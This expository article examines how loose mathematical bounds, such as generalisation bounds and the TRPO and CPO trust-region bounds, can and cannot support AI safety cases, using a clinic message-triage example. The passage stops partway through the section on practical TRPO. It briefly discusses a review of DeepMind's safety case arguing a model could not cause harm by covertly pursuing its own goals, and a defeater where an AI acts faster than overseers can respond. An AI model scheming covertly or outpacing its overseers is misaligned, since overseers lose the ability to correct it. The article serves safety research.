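# What loose theoretical guarantees can and cannot contribute to AI safety cases

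## What are safety cases, and what is a loose guarantee?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence in the draft AI safety cases comes from testing a model. Mathematics can also provide a guarantee, which is a proven statement that some quantity, such as an error rate, stays within a bound if certain premises hold. For large trained models, though, the bound is often so far from the true value that it rules out little or nothing, and sometimes nobody can check the premises. It is unclear how much such a guarantee helps someone decide whether to release a model.

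The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's guidance on acquiring equipment safely, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to show convincingly, clearly and soundly that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated environment. A case for a model that drafts emails therefore doesn't show that the same model can safely run a water pump. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the conclusion has to be about an outcome, such as the system being safe enough, rather than about whether developers followed a design standard.

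Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The early ones were narratives about a plant's design. Explicit arguments came in the late 1970s, when engineers found that a narrative could not account for a reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers. In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework for AI, and the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that models with certain dangerous capabilities would go on general release only after a governance body had approved a safety case. In September, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had extended the reviews to large internal rollouts. Practice is still limited. *Understanding as an Explicit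 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not give their customers safety cases to build on, and Feakins and her colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name while leaving out much of the method.

### The parts of a safety case

In an invented example, a group of clinics receives a million messages a year from patients and wants a language model to sort them into an urgent queue and a routine queue. The clinics could write their safety case in the notation used in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which has three basic parts: claims, arguments and evidence.

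A claim is a statement about the world. The clinics' top claim is that the model is safe enough to sort their messages for the next year. Nobody can check that directly, so the clinics break it into two narrower claims, that the model puts at most one message in 10,000 into the wrong queue and that a nurse reads every routine message within a day.

The argument is the reasoning that leads from the narrower claims to the broad one. In this example, the argument is that a patient is harmed only if the model misfiles a message and nobody notices in time, and that the clinics can tolerate the few delays that remain. It also assumes that the model can't hurt anyone in other ways, such as by leaking the messages, and this assumption is easy to leave unstated.

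The reasoning in a safety case ends in evidence. To support the misfiling claim, staff run the model on 30,000 old messages for which two doctors have already decided the right queue, and the model misfiles none of them.

A safety case also needs its defeaters, which are doubts that would break some part of it if they turned out to be right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types:

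- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. A nurse finds six misfiled messages in a single day's post.
- An undermining defeater concerns the quality of the evidence. The two doctors could see the model's answers while they were settling the right ones.
- An undercutting defeater concerns the step from evidence to claim. The 30,000 messages are all from summer, and the model will be working through the flu season.

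A safety case can miss fatal risks when nobody looks for defeaters. In September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers took four years over it, that the people who flew and serviced the aircraft had no part in it, and that it left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that killed the crew. He thought military safety cases had become self-fulfilling because their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe.

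### The anatomy of a guarantee

Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a safety case can use. A proof contributes a conditional statement that specifies the premises, the quantity being bounded, the bound, and the confidence with which the bound holds.

The clinics' test already yields a small guarantee. Suppose that the test messages and the future messages are independent draws from one source, and that staff fixed the model before they tested it. Then a clean run on 30,000 messages limits the misfiling rate to 0.01%, with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is short. A model that misfiles exactly 0.01% of messages gets any one of them right with probability 0.9999, and all 30,000 with probability

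$$0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.0498.$$

A worse model would produce a clean run even less often. So if the clinics announce the 0.01% limit whenever they see a clean run, they will be wrong by chance in fewer than 5% of tests.

The result depends heavily on its premises. Independent sampling from one source means that every message comes from the same pool and no message affects which others are drawn. If 30% of the pool is urgent, three independent draws are all urgent with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the three come from one patient writing about one emergency, the probability is close to 30%. Similarly, if the 30,000 test messages come from only 3,000 patients, each writing ten near-copies of the same message, the test is about as informative as 3,000 independent messages, and the limit it supports rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%.

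The quantity being bounded needs the same care. The theorem limits how often the model misfiles messages, but the clinics care about how often patients come to harm. The safety case needs a separate argument to connect the two, however rigorous the proof is.

The 95% confidence accounts only for bad luck in the draw of test messages, not for the chance that a premise is false. Barrett and colleagues make a related distinction in their study of confidence. A weather forecast may contain a probability, but how far to trust the forecaster is a separate number, based on the forecaster's record. They also worked through a seven-component fragment of a real template and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each component. By that standard, a bound at 95% confidence would use up the entire allowance for doubt by itself. More data can easily fix this, since a clean run on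 roughly 50,000 messages would raise the confidence in the clinics' bound to 99.3%, but it can't fix a false premise.

Guarantees also differ in whether they concern the average case or the worst case. A misfiling rate is an average over messages. Even a model with a rate of 0.001% could misfile every Welsh message, if one message in 100,000 is in Welsh. A worst-case guarantee would be that the model marks every message mentioning chest pain as urgent, and a single exception would refute it. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for rare inputs that slip through evaluation and then turn up in use. The Welsh messages fit this description because a test of 30,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none, while the clinics can expect ten a year.

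Many theorems combine the two. The clinics' bound limits an average, but it holds for any model and any source of messages. Theorems about training are often this general, and their bounds tend to be loose as a result. A limit that has to hold in the worst case the premises allow can be far above the true value in an ordinary case.

### Valid, loose and vacuous bounds

Suppose the model's true misfiling rate is 0.001%, or ten messages in a million. The clinics do not know this, but they have three theorems with true premises, each of which gives a different upper limit on the rate.

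| Proven upper limit | Multiple of the true rate | Misfiled messages it allows, per million | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 150,000 | all of them | valid, vacuous |
| 40% | 40,000 | 400,000 | valid, non-vacuous, very loose |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | valid, non-vacuous, somewhat loose |

A bound is valid if the true value lies within it, as it does for all three bounds here. A limit of 0.0005% would look more impressive but would be invalid. A bound can be invalid because a premise is false or the data sample is unlucky. A bound is loose if it is valid but far from the true value.

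A vacuous bound is so loose that it excludes nothing. The 150% limit is correct, but the clinics learn nothing from it because no model can misfile more than 100% of its messages. Such limits arise because many theorems take a measured error and add a penalty for what the measurement could have missed, and that penalty can be arbitrarily large. Here, a measured error of 2% plus a penalty of 148 percentage points gives the limit of 150%.

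A non-vacuous bound rules out some possibilities. The 40% limit rules out a model that sorts by tossing a coin, which would be wrong half the time when both queues are equally full. The limit therefore shows that the model has learned something, and for a long time theorists couldn't prove even that about a large neural network. But it still allows 400,000 misfiled messages in every million, which no clinic would accept.

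The 0.01% limit is also loose, at ten times the true value, but it still supports the claim the clinics wanted to make. A loose bound is good enough if it falls below the required threshold, but the thresholds in proposals for frontier AI are strict. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a number because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate one reliably.

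### Policies, rewards and distances

Some of the theorems concern how much a model changes during training, and they use the terms "policy" and "reward". A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For one message, the clinics' model might choose "urgent" with probability 0.9 and "routine" with probability 0.1. A reward is a number that scores what happens. If the right queue has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and this message is urgent, the policy's expected reward on it is 0.9.

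Now suppose a round of further training shifts the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. There are two common ways to measure the size of the change. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event, here 0.1. It is easy to interpret: with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward on this message cannot have moved by more than 0.1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, and its unit is the nat:

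$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037 \text{ nats}.$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and the same change measured from the new policy to the old one is 0.044 nats. It also has no upper limit, whereas total variation cannot exceed 1.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, that gives a limit of 0.135 against a true value of 0.1, which is loose but still useful. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, and the inequality is true but vacuous, because total variation can never exceed 1. Language models can reach 2 nats quickly because they write one token (a word or a fragment of one) after another, and the divergence adds up. A change averaging 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens, about a paragraph of text.

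### Two bodies of theorems

Trust-region theory concerns the updates made to a model during training, and learning theory concerns how the trained model handles new inputs. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, developers have to judge a new policy using data that the old policy collected. The estimate they compute is called the surrogate objective, and the trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be worth relying on. The theorems guarantee that the new policy's true expected reward is at least the estimate minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. Learning theory provides generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data from the same source as its training data. The limit is typically the training error plus a penalty that shrinks as the number of training examples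 grows. A safety case can use both theories, because developers must rule out that the last round of training made the model worse and must also give some reason to expect its future behaviour to resemble what they measured. In both theories the first term can be measured, and the looseness comes mostly from the penalty.

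## When does a mathematical bound count as evidence of safety?

A bound is evidence of safety if a safe model is more likely than an unsafe one to receive it. A proof alone can't meet this test, because a theorem is true whether the model is safe or unsafe.

### The likelihood ratio

To weigh a piece of evidence, an assessor can ask how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend a logarithmic version of it, which Good and Turing used for codebreaking in the Second World War, as one way to judge the evidence in a safety case. The ratio multiplies the odds that the claim is true:

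$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

Suppose the clinics are already 90% confident that their model is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 90 to 1, or 98.9% confidence. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves confidence at 90%. A reader who sees only the final figure could easily think that this worthless evidence had justified the 90%, so Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to look at the change in confidence as well as the final figure.

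A theorem alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is true whether or not the model is safe. The clinics' theorem is that a model with a misfiling rate of 0.01% has only a 4.98% chance of filing 30,000 independent messages without an error, and they could have proved this before they had a model. The evidence is that this model did file 30,000 messages without an error, and that those messages were independent draws. The theorem supplies the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability that an unsafe model would pass the test. The numerator is the probability that a safe model would pass, which is 74% for a model with a misfiling rate of 0.001%. The ratio is therefore about 15, enough to raise the clinics' confidence that the model is safe from 90% to 99.3%.

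By the same reasoning, a very loose bound is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the clinics got their 40% limit by adding a penalty of 40 percentage points to a measured error near zero. A model that misfiled one message in a hundred, which would be a disaster for them, would get a limit of about 41%. The small difference between the two limits comes entirely from the measured error, which the clinics knew before they applied the theorem. The 40% limit is good evidence against a failure nobody was worried about, which is that the model guesses at random.

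Test results can be equally weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that gives harmful output on 0.1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. The better model is only 1.3 times as likely to give no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts, so a clean run would move the clinics from 90% to 92%. Kaur also considers deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, surviving it is no evidence of safety, but if it breaks only 10% of safe models, a safe model is nine times as likely to survive as an unsafe one. A developer who reports a proven bound for a model should likewise report how often an unsafe model would have got the same bound.

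Kaur adds that rescoring or reformatting a result cannot increase the evidence it provides. If the clinics calculate a bound from their test results, they should count the results and the bound as one piece of evidence in the safety case.

### Doubt about the premises

So far the clinics have assumed that their premises are true. When they are unsure, their doubt about the premises can easily matter more than the bound.

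This problem came up in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that because people were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could safely treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when that reasoning is sound.

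Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that a system's failure rate is at most $y$, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading is that if the claim is right, the rate is exactly $y$, and if the claim is wrong, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

This formula is symmetric in the doubt $x$ and the bound $y$, so the larger of the two dominates the result. In practice, the doubt is nearly always larger. If an expert is 95% confident in a bound of one in a million, then $x = 0.05$, $y = 0.000001$, and the supportable failure probability is about 5%.

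| Confidence in the bound | Bound of 1 in 1,000 | Bound of 1 in a million | Bound of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.095% | 5.000% | 5.000% |
| 99% | 1.099% | 1.000% | 1.000% |
| 99.9% | 0.200% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Tightening the bound from one in a million to one in a billion changes nothing in the table, while raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers the supported failure probability fiftyfold. A loose bound can therefore support a lower failure probability than a tight one. If the clinics have checked the premises behind a bound of one in 1,000 and are 99.9% confident in them, the bound supports a failure probability of 0.2%, compared with 5% for a bound of one in a billion held with 95% confidence. By the same formula, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in one failure per 10,000 before they could treat one per 1,000 as certain.

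$x$ is a degree of belief about one particular system. It has to include doubts about the premises, so it can be much larger than the 5% allowance for chance error in a bound at 95% confidence.

Assuming that a system which breaks its bound will fail every time is harsh, and Bishop and colleagues themselves think the result is too conservative to be useful before the system has a record of operation. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives a milder version in which the assessor can name a worst plausible failure rate below 1. If the claim is one failure in a billion, the assessor has 99% confidence in it, and the worst case is one in 1,000, the resulting failure rate is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate. Tightening the original claim would still barely lower that figure.

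One thing that helps is a backup claim, meaning a weaker limit that would hold even if the main claim were false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, and that the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000. If the manufacturer could show that even the bad models have an accident at most once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000. A loose bound could serve as the backup claim, provided that its premises don't fail together with those of the main claim.

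The other remedy is a record of use without failures. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05% can support only a failure rate of about 1.05% before the system is used, but 50 demands without a failure bring this down to 0.057%. The improvement is fast because a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. No amount of successful operation brings the figure below the original 0.05% unless the expert says more about what they believe. The calculation assumes that the demands are typical of future use and that somebody would notice every failure. The remedy works well for delayed messages but poorly for a harm so severe that society must prevent even the first case.

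### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even when every stated premise is true, somebody may have made a mistake in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Let $f$ be the chance that an argument for safety is flawed, $r$ the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $s$ the probability if it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

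$$(1-f)\,r + f\,s.$$

A report can supply only $r$, the probability of catastrophe assuming its argument is sound. If $r$ is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in 1,000, then the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

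One in 1,000 is a realistic or even optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State that some people feared could turn the Earth into "strange matter". The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but it took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected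 estimate of the risk was lower than the original, but the experts had still missed the gap.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds: the general theory may be inadequate, the model of the particular case may be inadequate, or the calculations may be wrong. A computer can check each step of a mathematical guarantee's proof, which removes most of the doubt about the calculations. It can't establish that the theorem's assumptions describe the neural network on the clinics' server. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

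One fair objection to this reasoning is that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than reported, as it did for the collider. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that every argument may contain a flaw, so no argument could ever meet their standard. They answer that independent arguments reduce the doubt. The safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, had three layers, each designed to hold if the previous one failed. Their own argument might also be wrong, but even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion report in their example would justify a figure of only about one in ten million.

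### Assurance 2.0 and the dispute over numbers

These formulas need numerical estimates of doubt. The most developed way to get them is Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name. Assessors first check the logic of the case, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and only then consider numerical confidence.

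The narrower claims have to entail the broader one, and any condition that the step depends on goes into a separate side-claim where people can challenge it. The clinics would first claim what they measured, that the model misfiled none of 30,000 test messages. They would then cite the theorem to reach the claim they can use, that the model will misfile at most 0.01% of next year's messages. The side-claim for this second step states the theorem's premises, that both sets of messages are independent draws from one source.

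Suppose a nurse then attaches a defeater to the side-claim because all the test messages came from the summer. Until somebody deals with it, the claim about next year and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, but not as false, since the model may be fine in winter. The clinics can refute the defeater by testing on winter messages, change the case or the system, or accept the problem as a residual doubt if they judge it insignificant. They are finished when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that they also record why they dismissed a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Some defeaters are hard to dismiss. In an example case, Barrett and colleagues leave unresolved the possibility that an AI could act faster than its overseers can respond.

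The numerical stage is the controversial one. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA. Most of the proposers had offered a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got implausible answers. In one, the argument for a system's safety was that engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They concluded that these methods needed validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

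Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that such results arise when people use a probability calculation to detect bad logic. Under Assurance 2.0, an assessor would reject the case with the 0.01% hazard list before calculating anything. Their new method would also multiply by confidence in the list, so the answer would drop to 0.009%. Graydon and Holloway also gave the example of a method that averages confidence across subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

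These replies address the counterexamples, but they are not the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine confidence by multiplying it across subclaims or adding up the doubts. They recently stopped recommending either method for general use because the resulting confidence in the top-level claim is always very low. The 99.3% that Barrett and colleagues required of each component came from those two methods, so it may be too demanding when several different arguments support the same claim.

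People who have tried to put numbers on AI safety cases tend to find the process more useful than the numbers. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify but thought that producing them improved the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two of them weighed the evidence by judging how much more likely it would be if the claims were true than if they were false. They said this made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that the results were "not directly useful".

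Describing risk in words can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers gave more weight to numerical risk estimates than to the engineers' worries about the seals.

Rough numbers are usually enough to judge a mathematical bound. Whether the clinics' doubt about a premise is 1% or 10%, a bound of one in a million doesn't justify claiming a failure rate anywhere near that low. They can reach that conclusion without defending either figure, and it gives them a reason to work on the premise. Rough numbers are much less suitable for showing that a system only just meets a strict threshold.

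### Four questions to ask of any bound

The formula $x + y - xy$ suggests what to check. The bound itself is $y$, and it has to be small enough. The doubt $x$ has several sources. The bounded quantity may not be the harm that matters, a premise may be false of the real system, or people may use the system in conditions that the theorem does not cover. That gives four questions:

1. Is the bound below the threshold that the safety claim needs?
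2. Does it limit the harm in question?
3. Has anyone checked its premises on the system as built?
4. Does it cover the conditions of use?

If the answer to any of them is "no", the number can't support the safety claim by itself, and a better answer to another question won't make up for it. The doubts also add up. If the clinics have a 1% doubt about each of the last three questions, the total could be as high as 3%, and under the pessimistic formula no bound can bring the clinics' figure below that.

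A bound can be compared with a threshold only if both are in the same units. The clinics' limit applies to each message, whereas Clymer and colleagues' example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe covers a whole deployment. If a model handles a million requests, the bound on each request would have to be about one in a billion to meet that 0.1% threshold.

A bound can limit the wrong harm, because people often measure what is convenient. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War, when American analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft. They found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. The DeepMind reviewers found a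 similar gap in the company's argument that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any concealment. Even a perfect bound on a model's stealth would not limit that kind of harm.

Checking premises on the system as built means checking the version that people will run. If the clinics' supplier compresses the model after the test to make it cheaper, the clean run was on a different model from the one the clinics use. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that whenever a safety case relies on a theory, someone should confirm that the theory suits the context and that the case meets the theory's criteria. Confirming this is often harder than checking the proof, because a theorem may assume something about every possible input, while engineers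 can inspect only some of them.

The conditions of use can change after every premise has passed its check. The DeepMind case concerned "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted the company to say how long the case would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. The clinics would need to settle the same things for their bound, because flu season changes what patients write about, and once patients learn that certain words get a faster reply, they will start using them.

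## What do trust-region theorems guarantee, and did the algorithms built on them deliver it?

Trust-region theorems bound how much a policy's expected reward can fall, or its expected cost can rise, in a single training update. At the settings people use in practice, the bound is often larger than the worst possible change. The algorithms built on these theorems often still train well, but in a 2019 benchmark, the one with a safety guarantee exceeded its safety limit by far more than two methods without such a guarantee.

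### Comparing a new policy with an old one

The theorems concern tasks with many steps. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current situation, called the state. The action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the return lies between 0 and 100.

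The advantage of an action is the change in expected return if the old policy takes that action once and then carries on as normal. Write $A_\pi(s,a)$ for the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ under the old policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of $\pi$. A result from Kakade and Langford's work in 2002, the performance difference identity, gives the return of any new policy $\pi'$:

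$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma A_\pi(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 A_\pi(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

For the proof, let $V(s)$ be the old policy's average return from state $s$. The advantage of an action is the expected value of $r + \gamma V(s_{\text{next}}) - V(s)$, where $r$ is the reward. If we add up this expression along a run of the new policy, with the usual discounting, the value of the second state appears once with weight $\gamma$ and once with weight $-\gamma$, so it cancels. The same happens at every later state, which leaves the return of the run minus the value of the starting state. Averaged over runs, this is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$.

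The identity is exact, but developers can't use it directly because it averages over the states that the new policy visits, and they have only run the old policy. The surrogate objective, $L_\pi(\pi')$, is the same expression averaged over the old policy's states instead.

This substitution does no harm in the clinics' model, because sorting one message doesn't affect which message arrives next. It matters when actions affect later states. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a crate through two corridors and earns a reward of 1 if the crate arrives intact. Driving fast in the first corridor shifts the crate, and driving fast in the second drops a crate that has already shifted. The old policy always drives slowly. The new one drives fast 10% of the time in each corridor. Judged on the old policy's data, driving fast in either corridor alone looks harmless, so the surrogate shows no change in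 reward. But the new policy drops 1% of the crates, and it would drop 9% if it drove fast 30% of the time.

The error grows with the square of the change, both in this example and in general, because the surrogate accounts for the new policy's first departure from the old one but not for what happens when it departs again. If a departure has probability $\alpha$ at each step, two departures have probability of order $\alpha^2$.

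### The TRPO bound

Kakade and Langford also proved a bound on the surrogate's error, but only for new policies that mix the old policy with one other. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any policy that chooses actions by probability. Their bound is

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi, \pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

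Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the KL divergence between the two policies in the state where they differ most.

The bound leads to an algorithm that never makes the policy worse, a property called monotonic improvement. The algorithm computes the surrogate minus the penalty for each candidate policy and picks the candidate with the highest result. The old policy is one of the candidates and has no penalty, so the chosen policy's guaranteed return is at least the old policy's return.

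With $\epsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600. That value of $\epsilon$ favors the guarantee, because a single action that permanently wrecks a robot could lower the return by up to 100. TRPO, the practical algorithm from Schulman and colleagues, allowed a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per update in its robot experiments. The penalty for an update of that size is 396, though the return can change by at most 100. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy that stays within 0.01 nats of the old one in every state can raise the surrogate by at most about 14. So the theorem never guarantees improvement for an update that uses the full 0.01 nats.

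The updates have to be tiny to keep the guarantee. Even if every state offered the largest possible improvement, the best guaranteed update would move the action probabilities by about a quarter of a percentage point and raise the return by about 0.25. If the available improvement were a hundredth as large, the guaranteed gain per update would be ten thousand times smaller. At that rate, raising the return from 0 to 100 would take about four million updates.

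### The CPO bounds

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the same ideas to safety. Its algorithm, CPO, tries to maximize reward while keeping the expected discounted total of a separate cost to at most a limit $d$. The cost might be 1 for every step that a robot spends in an unsafe area. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the best surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most $d$ and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$.

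Proposition 1 of their paper limits how far the reward can fall in one update, and Proposition 2 limits how far the cost can exceed $d$:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In these formulas $\epsilon$ is an average over the new policy's actions, taken in whichever state makes that average largest in size, and $\epsilon_C$ is the same thing for costs. With $\epsilon_C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the worst-case excess is the product of three numbers:

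- The surrogate's error is at most $2\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$, or 200, times the total variation distance between the states that the two policies visit.
- That distance is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99, times the average distance between their action choices, because one different action can affect every later state.
- The average distance between their action choices is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or 0.0707, by Pinsker's inequality.

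The product is about 1,400. A robot in danger at every step has a total discounted cost of 100, so a guarantee of "at most 1,400 over the limit" is vacuous. Part of the problem is that the second and third factors multiply to 7, but a total variation distance can't be more than 1. Replacing the 7 with a 1 would reduce the bound to 200, still twice the highest possible cost.

Smaller updates help, but slowly:

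| Allowed KL divergence per update | TRPO penalty | CPO worst-case excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396 | 1,400 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 140 |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.000000005 | 0.0002 | 1 |

To guarantee an excess of at most 1, developers would need a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than the usual setting. The TRPO penalty falls faster in the table because it depends on the KL divergence in the worst state, which is much harder to control than the average.

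The length of the task matters just as much. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, the CPO bound becomes vacuous once $\gamma$ passes about 0.88, which corresponds to a task of roughly eight steps. (Language models take one step per token, so their bounds grow with the length of the response.) Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments, where the bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. In one experiment, a simulated robot collected apples on a map with eight bombs, and each bomb it hit counted 1 toward a limit of 0.1. The bound would rule out hitting all eight only if $\epsilon_C$ were below about 0.0014.

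Even a tight version of this bound would limit an imperfect measure of safety. Like the clinics' misfiling rate, it is an average, so it can look acceptable even if a few runs are disastrous. It is also discounted, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident 500 steps into a run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

### What the working algorithms changed

The algorithms people run differ from the ones in the theorems in three ways. Each difference violates an assumption of the theorems, so the guarantees don't apply to the updates people use in training.

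Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint that capped the KL divergence at $\delta$, because the theoretical value of $C$ would make the steps very small and they found it hard to choose a smaller value that worked reliably. The guarantee of monotonic improvement requires the gain in the surrogate to exceed the penalty, and the cap does not ensure this. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the solution to TRPO's approximate problem always lies at the edge of the trust region. The algorithm therefore tries to take the largest step allowed on every update, even though the theory favours very small ones.

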